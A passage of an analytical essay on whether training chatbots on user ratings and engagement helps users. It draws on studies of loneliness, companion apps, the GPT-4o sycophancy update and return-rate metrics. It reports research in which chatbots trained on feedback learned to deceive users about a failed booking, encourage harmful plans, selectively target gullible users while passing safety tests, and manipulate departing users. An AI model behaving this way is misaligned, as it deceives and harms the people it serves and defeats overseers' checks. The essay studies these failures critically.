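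A correlation above the threshold does not guarantee safety either. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a bell curve, the damage is slight. When very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this as the difference between optimisation becoming useless and becoming actively harmful. For a chatbot, the dangerous case would be a few replies that are enormously appealing for reasons that have little to do with how much they help.

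### When heavy use goes with low value

Companies often measure how much people use a product instead of asking whether they approve of it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, but which can observe only what users do.

They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. If the guest wants it moved, a host who takes the empty bowl as a request for more will make matters worse. Refilling a bowl of salad would be fine.

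The model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the latest item. The researchers had posts and videos in mind, but an item could equally be one exchange with a chatbot. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

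Each item is worth $v$ to system 2 until it has had enough, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth $W$. After each item there is a probability $q$ that system 2 still wants more. The probability that an item appeals to system 1 is its *moreishness*, written here as $m$. If the user visits at all, the expected net value of a session and its expected length are

$$\text{value} = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{mW}{1 - m}, \qquad \text{length} = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{m}{1 - m}$$

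The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that matches the user's system 2 preferences. The second covers the part after that, when system 1 keeps the user there against those preferences and each item takes up time that would have been better spent elsewhere.

Suppose each exchange with a chatbot is worth 3, the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere, and system 2 wants five exchanges on average ($q = 0.8$). With no moreishness, the session lasts five exchanges and is worth 10. If the company raises moreishness to 0.9, the session lasts 14 exchanges but is worth only 1. If the company instead makes the chatbot interesting enough that system 2 itself wants 14 exchanges, the session is worth 28. The company sees the same session length in the last two cases.

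If the company keeps raising moreishness, the user's net value reaches zero at about 0.91. Beyond that point, system 2 expects to lose by visiting, so it stays away. The company would see use climb steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only moreishness, sessions are longest when they leave the user with no net value.

They show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value. They also show that the most engaging design can differ from the most valuable one for two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold system 2's interest for longer while offering less value per item. In the second case, a person who wants to pair earphones with a phone may watch five poor videos when one good one would have done.

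The model explains how heavy use could accompany low value, but doesn't estimate how moreish any real chatbot is. It also assumes that the planning self is right about what is good for the user. The lonely person may plan to spend every evening with the chatbot and never regret it. Any harm would then come from a mistake about the future or a lack of other options, not from a conflict between two selves.

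Shirali (2025) extended the model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* and asked whether users could correct such a system themselves. One example is a therapy chatbot that validates its users' feelings, which keeps them talking but may delay their progress. Users can discourage this behaviour by refusing to engage with validating sessions. If these sessions last twice as long as useful ones, a user who always accepts useful sessions must refuse more than half of the validating ones before useful sessions bring the system more engagement.

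Each refusal gives up some comfort now for better sessions later, so it benefits only users who look far enough ahead. In Shirali's model, the algorithm in effect aligns users who don't to its own objective. Adding a button for registering strong disinterest greatly reduces how far ahead users have to look, even if pressing it brings no reward. Without the button, people who may be using a therapy chatbot because they are already struggling have to look further ahead.

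### Ratings that come too early

In the example of the 100 replies, approval reflected the whole benefit of a reply, but in practice much of the benefit may come after the rating. Suppose approval reflects only a fraction $k$ of the benefit, so that $a = kb + p$. Selecting for approval then reduces the benefit when $k + 2\rho < 0$. If people notice half of the benefit by the time they rate a reply, the threshold for $\rho$ moves from −0.5 to −0.25. If they notice none of it, selection reduces the benefit whenever the correlation is negative, and has no effect on it on average when the correlation is zero.

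Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, that developers focus on what people prefer in the moment and give too little attention to longer-term consequences. They call this *alignment myopia*. The mistake is to assume that satisfaction now is a reliable guide to benefit later, and a company could make it even if it measured satisfaction perfectly.

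Denton and colleagues compare the immediate benefits of AI with its possible long-term harms in four areas: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. A person who uses AI to do something they can't do alone feels capable at once but may miss the practice that would have taught them the skill. In a year-long study they cite, AI made cancer specialists more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. A chatbot that never gets angry or needs anything can relieve loneliness right away, but may over time make friends seem like hard work. A rating the user gives at the time can reflect the relief but not the harm that comes later.

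Measuring over a longer period doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites. Developers first optimised these systems for clicks and likes, then realised that these could diverge from users' longer-term interests and turned to "long-term value". In practice this usually meant retention, which is whether people keep coming back. Retention is measured over months, but it also counts people who have come to depend on the app. Denton and colleagues want developers to train on evidence about users' lives over time, which would require measures that don't yet exist at scale.

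They caution that training on short-term preferences is only one source of the risks they describe, and that it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular model behaviour when so much else is going on. They also cite evidence of lasting benefits, including for people who use AI companions and already have a moderate social network. Their paper makes a stronger case that ratings omit some effects than that those effects are bad overall, since an immediate rating misses delayed benefits as well as delayed harms.

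They also see a risk of paternalism. If a company sets aside what users prefer in favour of what is good for them, someone has to decide what is good for them, and standards of wellbeing differ between people and cultures.

### What is wrong with pursuing a proxy

Everyone uses proxies, so pursuing one can't be wrong in itself. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) tried to identify when doing so becomes a problem. He describes a couple who spoiled a holiday with friends by refusing to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than friendship. *Value capture* happens when a person has rich or still-developing values, encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets that version dominate their decisions.

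Someone who wants to feel healthier can use a daily step target without value capture if they check after a few months whether they do feel healthier, and drop the target if they don't. Nguyen objects to value capture because people let an institution decide what matters to them. They adopt values that the institution designed to be easy to measure and compare, and Nguyen argues that they then stop adjusting those values in light of their own experience. This would be a loss even if pursuing the number happened to benefit them.

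Groups can lose control of a proxy too, sometimes without noticing. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, people describe their values as before but use a metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. A product team might still sincerely say that it wants to help lonely people connect, but choose between two versions of a chatbot by comparing return visits.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong but looks for the explanation in outcomes. Proxies always leave something out, but they are useful because the full value is often impossible to measure. So Neth asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse.

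Neth starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy covers only some of the things that matter. Maximising the proxy drives everything else to its lowest possible level, because as long as any of it remains, the optimiser can give up a little more in exchange for a higher score. The model also suggests why there might be a trade-off between pleasing and helping users, even if the two were unrelated at first. A user's time is limited, so an hour spent with a chatbot can't be spent with a friend.

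Optimising a proxy that omits something valuable can still leave the world better off, depending on where it starts. In one of Neth's examples, the true value of a world is its happiness plus its beauty, and the proxy is happiness alone. The available resources allow about 3.3 units of each, or about 4.25 of one and none of the other. If a world starts with 3 of each, optimising the proxy lowers its true value from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, its true value rises from 4 to about 4.25, even though it loses all its beauty.

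Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if the proxy ignores something that isn't already at its minimum, and reducing it to the minimum would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Friendship seems to meet this condition for many people, since no number of pleasant evenings would make up for losing every friend. The condition may not hold for someone who already has no friends.

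When the condition holds, maximising the proxy will eventually make things worse than they were at the start. The proof doesn't establish how soon this happens, and a company may never push its metric that far or have that much control over its users' lives. Neth's result is therefore a reason to expect trouble from unlimited optimisation, but a weaker reason to expect it from a modest change to a chatbot.

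Anyone who makes decisions by maximising a number faces a dilemma, because a measure that includes everything that matters is too complicated to write down, and one simple enough to use will leave out something important. Neth considers several ways out, including replacing the proxy from time to time and using several at once. The most practical option is to optimise for a while, stop if things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy.

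This is close to Nguyen's controlled use of a step count, but it depends on being able to tell when things are getting worse. A person with a fitness tracker can notice that they feel no healthier, but the team behind a companion app sees only its metrics and may have released several new versions by the time a user has lost touch with friends.

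## The view that satisfied users are usually better off

A user is better placed than a product team to notice that they are losing touch with friends, and people who take satisfaction at face value start from this point. They accept that ratings sometimes mislead, as the hearts for goodbyes did, but they think a product has usually improved the lives of the people who like it. On this view, anyone who believes a satisfied user is worse off needs evidence about that user.

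### What the user knows

A person who talks to a chatbot every evening may know that their sister gives bad advice, that their old friends mostly meet to drink, and that their last dinner party was miserable. The company has only a chat log, so if it decides to steer heavy users towards their friends, it relies on a generalisation about lonely people. That generalisation may be false, and even if it is true on average, it will be wrong for some users, such as a nurse who works nights or someone who has just left a violent partner. The user also has far more at stake than the company.

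This is an old liberal argument against forcing people to do what others think is good for them, but it still allows advice. A chatbot can ask whether the person has written to the old colleague and still respect their judgement, whereas shutting itself off at nine would override it.

People's choices between available options are also evidence of what they value. Economists call this *revealed preference*. The lonely person could have watched television, gone to bed or called the sister. Someone who still picks the chatbot on the hundredth evening knows it well and probably prefers it to those alternatives. Return visits alone might reflect wanting without liking, but a high rating makes that less likely. If the design were keeping people on the chatbot against their own plans, some of them should regret it and say so when asked.

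However, people's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they value. Someone who doesn't realise that a habit is driving their friends away will choose it anyway and may rate it highly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended a version of this view that accepts that users can misjudge their own wellbeing. According to Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, he sees no problem with users who get good advice, move towards their own goals and grow more satisfied with life over the years. He worries about users who think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudges them away from their longer-term wellbeing, "however they define it". That standard avoids much of the paternalism because the goals are the user's own, but the company can't tell from a rating given after one conversation whether it has met it.

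### Relief and the surgeon's dilemma

Doctors routinely relieve pain without curing its cause, and few people think that relief is worthless. This weakens the wireheading view's objection that soothing removes a bad feeling but leaves its cause.

Surgeons once had a similar worry, that relieving sudden, severe abdominal pain might hide a problem the pain would help them diagnose, but later evidence went against it. *Preoperative pain treatment in acute abdomen in Osogbo, Nigeria* quotes the surgeon Zachary Cope's earlier advice that withholding morphine might seem cruel but was really kind. *Clinical therapeutic effects of opioid analgesia for acute abdominal pain* cites more than a decade of findings that opioid pain relief is not associated with more errors in diagnosis or treatment. Leaving pain untreated can even make diagnosis harder, because a patient in agony may not cooperate with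 an examination.

Relief from loneliness could work the same way. Someone who feels wretched may find it hard to write to an old colleague, and a pleasant evening might make it easier the next day. But a patient given morphine still has a surgeon looking for the cause, so the medical evidence shows only that relief need not hide a problem when someone keeps looking for it. A lonely person may have nobody doing that, and their low mood may be the only thing that would have prompted them to act.

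### Fifteen minutes with a companion

The best experimental evidence for this view comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a friendly chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot that posed as a human. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

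| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a stranger did, while the drop in the YouTube group was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, though the results held when they included those people. After all exclusions, 54 people remained in the chatbot group and 46 in the human group, too few to establish that a chatbot reduces loneliness as well as a person does.

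A second experiment lasted a week. The 314 people who completed the chatbot condition talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after. A control group of 362 only answered the loneliness questions each day. People who had just used the chatbot were less lonely than the control group overall, and clearly so on four of the seven days. But the control group's loneliness also fell over the week, at least as fast as the chatbot users' did, so there was no sign that the relief from each session accumulated. The abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the reductions as "momentary".

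De Freitas and colleagues also investigated why the chatbot helped. Among 1,381 people, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant built on the same language model reduced it by 2.1, while a bot that could only do tasks such as arithmetic and grammar did not reduce it. Feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than the chatbot's perceived competence did. Asking about loneliness beforehand might have led people to report an improvement, so in a final experiment the researchers asked 713 people only afterwards. Those who had used the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, against 36.9 for those who had used the limited bot.

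In the week-long study, a separate group who only imagined using the chatbot predicted a drop of 4.4 points per session, while the actual drop was 5.9. This suggests that hype doesn't explain the benefit. It also counts against the claim that people know best, since this group misjudged how a chatbot would make them feel 15 minutes later.

A more recent trial had a less favourable result. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment there with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026)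 notes that the paired students had briefly met in person first, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Either could have put the chatbot at a disadvantage.

The students' later behaviour is a small test of revealed preference. Those paired with another person, the one activity that reduced loneliness, were the most likely to keep up their routine, followed by the chatbot group and then the journal writers. But more students stuck with the chatbot than with journaling, although it had done no more for their loneliness. Their choices may have been based on mood, which the chatbot did improve.

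Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, noted that students have many chances to meet people, and that companions might be more valuable to isolated people such as some older adults. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, has made a similar case for people with disabilities who need a connection. A product can cause *displacement*, the harm of taking the place of something better, only if something better was available. A chatbot that is as good as a journal entry and more pleasant may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone.

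### What Replika's users reported

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2021 survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. The researchers emailed randomly chosen people from a list of the app's users and gave each participant a $20 gift card. On a standard scale, 90% of the students were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely.

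About half the participants described Replika as a friend or companion, 18% reported something like therapy, and 24% reported positive changes in their lives, such as handling stress in a relationship better, while 37% reported none of these benefits. Thirty people, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the other participants, 23% reported that Replika had stimulated their relationships with other people, 8% that it had displaced them, and 69% reported neither.

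These answers support the idea that relief can free people to deal with the cause of their distress. But the survey had no comparison group, and people could easily miss an effect like displacement. It also left out anyone who had quit within a month. Suppose 1,000 people try an app and it helps 500 of them. If 80% of those it helps stay past the first month, and 20% of the others do, a survey of the 500 who remain will show that the app helped 400 of them, a success rate of 80% instead of the true 50%.

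That would be a serious flaw in a study of whether to recommend the app to new users. It matters less to the claim that *satisfied* users are usually better off. If people tend to leave an app that doesn't help them, those who stay will be better off than those who quit. It becomes a problem if people stay for some other reason.

The thirty reports are the most important in the survey and the hardest to interpret, because nobody can know what those people would have done without Replika. Maples and colleagues caution that selection bias could affect their positive findings. At the time, Replika also used scripts written by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. Other products may do much worse. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a test of 29 commercially available chatbots in which none responded adequately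 to a crisis.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices. On 7 August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. After protests, it brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Many users objected to losing the choice of model. One compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and insists that the child doesn't know what it wants. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others.

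The protests continued on a larger scale. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Of the nearly 23,000 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count towards two categories. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users built their own versions of the model.

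These people valued GPT-4o, but they were a small and vocal group. The posts Lai analysed came from 381 accounts, and those Wu analysed came from 6,270. OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement partly by reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because only paying users could choose it and they had to select it over a newer default.

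The strength of the protests also doesn't show whether GPT-4o was good for the protesters. Patient B-19 protested vigorously when his brain-stimulation session ended, though he may never have found the stimulation pleasant. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that #keep4o was a grief reaction driven by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". But people also grieve for friends who were good for them. A user quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, and the grief in such posts is no reason to disbelieve them.

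### Whether the market punishes products that don't help

Even if a product can please people without helping them, competition might solve the problem. People who get no lasting benefit should eventually leave, so a company that wants to keep its customers for years has to help them.

User satisfaction is a good sign of benefit when users can see the outcome and trace it to the product. A driver whose navigation app leads them to the wrong street knows within minutes what went wrong and can install another. Companies also respond quickly to qualities that users can perceive. OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o's supporters helped shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

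A simple model shows what happens when the outcome is harder to trace. Let $p$ be how much better or worse an evening with the product feels than the user's best alternative, $d$ its later effect on the user's life, and $s$ the share of that later effect that the user notices and attributes to the product. The product is good for the user if $p + d > 0$, but the user keeps it if

$$p + s\,d > 0$$

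Suppose one chatbot is soothing but isolating, with $p = 3$ and $d = -5$. Another nags the user to see friends, with $p = -1$ and $d = 5$.

| Chatbot | True value | Perceived value if $s = 0.1$ | Perceived value if $s = 0.8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soothing | −2 | +2.5 | −1 |
| Nagging | +4 | −0.5 | +3 |

Users keep the nagging chatbot and drop the soothing one when they trace most of the later effects to the chatbots. When they trace only a tenth of those effects, they do the reverse, and competition favours the product that harms them. Users stay with the soothing chatbot until they trace 60% of the harm to it.

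Isolation is likely to have a low $s$. It develops over months, while friends are also moving away and having children, so the user can easily blame them or getting older. It may also increase demand for the product that caused it, since a person with fewer friends has more empty evenings. A sister or a doctor might notice and point it out, which would raise $s$, but the most isolated users have the fewest people who could notice.

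Retention can also be high because leaving is hard. Users can't easily take a shared history with them, and some don't see a companion on another model as the same one. One user in Lai's sample wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Companion apps show both the strength and the weakness of market discipline. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports that users have long sessions but that many leave in the long run, as we would expect if many people find that the apps don't help. But a company can reduce these losses either by making the app more useful or by making it unpleasant to leave. In the paper's audit of 1,200 farewells, some manipulative replies suggested that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, and others carried on as if the user had never said goodbye.

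### What this view predicts

The three views imply different results if researchers took a well-liked companion chatbot away from randomly chosen users for several months. If satisfied users are usually better off, most of those who lost the chatbot should end up worse off by their own long-term standards, with no more human company than before. If the chatbot had been wireheading them, their low mood should return and prompt some of them to contact friends again. Ordinary proxy failure is compatible with either result, depending on the relationship between pleasing users and helping them.

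This view also predicts that satisfied users will usually stay satisfied when they have better information. Suppose an app showed its users an accurate record of how often they had seen friends before and after they started using it. Most satisfied users would keep using the app and rate it about as highly as before. If the wireheading view is right, many would lower their ratings after learning that they now saw friends less often.

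Finally, when a company releases a version that users rate more highly, users' lives should usually improve too, and this should remain true as the company keeps optimising for ratings. The proxy-failure view predicts that the link between ratings and wellbeing will weaken as optimisation continues and may eventually reverse.

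## Does optimising for user approval produce systems that game it?

Researchers can test whether ratings lose their meaning as a company optimises for them by training a chatbot on approval and watching how its behaviour changes. This is quicker than following users for years.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users and rate its replies. They trained the chatbot towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising. They used four kinds of conversation.

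| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Support for something harmful the user badly wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error, which the user couldn't see | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it, which put the user in a good mood for later ratings | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
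| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot rarely did anything harmful at the start, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the first.

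The chatbot failed in three ways. In the therapy and politics conversations, users already wanted encouragement or agreement and rewarded it, so the chatbot exploited a bad proxy without changing anyone's mind. In the booking conversations, it gave the user false information, and the user then rated a trip that didn't exist. In the advice conversations, it changed what users did so that they would rate it more highly later, which is feedback tampering. The same training method produced all three, depending on which one earned reward in each situation.

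The best-known result comes from a version of the therapy conversations in which only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful plans. The chatbot saw a short description of each user, which implied that these "gameable" users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sound advice. It still learned to do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

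Training on approval favours targeting gameable users however few they are, provided the chatbot can tell who they are. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and give a thumbs up only to encouragement, while everyone else gives one only to sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns a thumbs up 98% of the time, while encouraging the gameable users and giving the rest sound advice earns one every time.

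That condition matters because even a fairly accurate clue can make targeting lose more thumbs up than it gains. Suppose a clue in the conversation correctly flags 90% of gameable users but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 10,000 users, of whom 200 are gameable, it would flag 180 gameable users and 980 others. Encouraging everyone flagged would gain 180 thumbs up and lose 980. Targeting produces a net gain only if the clue wrongly flags fewer than 180 of the other 9,800 users, or just under 2% of them. The descriptions in the experiment gave the chatbot a strong clue. A real chatbot would have to rely on what people write, although one that remembers months of conversations has much more evidence.

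Williams and colleagues had trouble detecting and fixing the problem. Their trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the test scores. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking, which is harder to spot.

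When the researchers let a trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. It may have learned to rationalise, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

Simulated users can't show how often real people reward harmful replies, because the researchers decided when the simulated users would do so. Williams and colleagues think a small minority of real users plausibly behave this way, and they acknowledge that the advice conversations were unrealistic. The simulated conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, so they didn't capture later complaints, such as one from a traveller who discovers at the airport that there is no booking.

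Real feedback is also much sparser. If one message in a thousand gets a heart, as happens at Meta, a million messages produce about 1,000 hearts. A 2% minority reacting at the usual rate would contribute about 20, which is not much for a model to learn from.

Meta's experiment shows a milder version of the problem with real users. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because people seldom gave hearts to refusals. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. Both versions of the chatbot trained on hearts scored lower on safety than the baseline, even though their training included a separate reward for safety.

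### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o gave users' ratings more influence over ChatGPT by adding a reward based on their thumbs up and thumbs down. The update also aimed to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

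Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal subtracts two points for a flattering reply and the thumbs signal adds three. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, flattery lowers the model's total score by one point. If it has 50%, flattery raises the score by half a point. Flattery starts to raise the score once the weight passes 40%, so several changes that are each harmless alone could together push the model past that point.

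The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small group of users who then tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test results and decided to launch the update.

According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions and tried the best few on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and was too extravagant in its praise.

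OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day.

The company promised to treat problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish known limitations with each update.

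The backlash partly supports the view that users can look after themselves, since they noticed the flattery within days and objected. But the A/B test had not detected the problem. Perhaps people enjoy an occasional flattering reply but tire of repeated flattery, or perhaps the people who complained were not typical users.

The backlash also had a limited effect, because the version that flattered users most obviously was replaced by one that still flattered them, but less obviously. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from March called GG, keeping its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman had called too sycophantic.

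It's uncertain how much of this the thumbs reward caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without that reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff similarly concluded that the training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

### Return rates as a measure of success

OpenAI's product team also watched how often people came back. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial among colleagues, who had judged their work by how impressive the technology was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

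An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is probably true of most users, but return rates also include people who come back because something has gone wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Some people were returning for hours every day. Cases collected by reporters can't establish how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway, but they do show that the measure can count someone in serious trouble as a loyal user.

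GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer. In October, according to four employees, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI may not have trained its models directly on return rates, since a return visit can't easily be traced to a particular reply. But choosing between finished versions by their return rates is also a form of optimisation. If a company picks the version with the highest return rate out of five, and the rates follow a bell curve, the winner will be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. If each new round starts from the last winner, these gains can add up over several updates.

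### Which harms users' ratings catch

Ratings from real conversations give some idea of which problems users notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for *disempowerment potential* in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that aren't their own, or act against their own values. In some of the worst examples, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that people were conspiring against them, or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

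Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

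The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline.

A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. In these, ratings were still above the baseline when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below it when they seemed to have acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own.

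The difference makes sense from the user's side. Someone whom Claude has convinced that colleagues are spying on them feels finally understood, not misled, and some users with such beliefs thanked Claude for opening their eyes. But when a user sends an ex-partner a message that Claude wrote and the ex-partner blocks them, the user knows what happened and where the message came from. Some of these users told Claude that they instantly regretted it.

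User feedback can catch a harm if the user recognises it and connects it to the chatbot before giving a rating. It will tend to miss false beliefs while people still hold them, and harms that develop slowly, such as isolation. It will also miss harm to people who don't rate the conversation, such as a user's partner whom the chatbot has called a narcissist.

Even the low ratings for regretted actions don't show that ratings identify most harmful actions. Sharma and colleagues found many of these cases because users had expressed regret, so they were partly selecting for unhappy users. Someone who acted on bad advice and never came back to complain wouldn't be in this group.

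The high ratings have other possible explanations. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Perhaps they liked Claude's warmth and would have liked it as much if Claude had challenged them. The pattern held across all subjects, so more generous ratings for personal conversations don't fully explain it.

Training on these ratings might make disempowering replies more common, but modern reward models do more than predict user ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that other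 training goals can offset the effect of optimising for user approval. However, those goals did not make the reward model favour safer replies.

### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Manipulative replies from companion apps clearly raise the metric, but it is hard to tell where the behaviour came from. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, researchers had a language model pose as a user of six popular apps, exchange a few messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to these goodbyes were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It is designed for wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

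The researchers then tested the effects of such replies by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each participant received one of six scripted replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to quit the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
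| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
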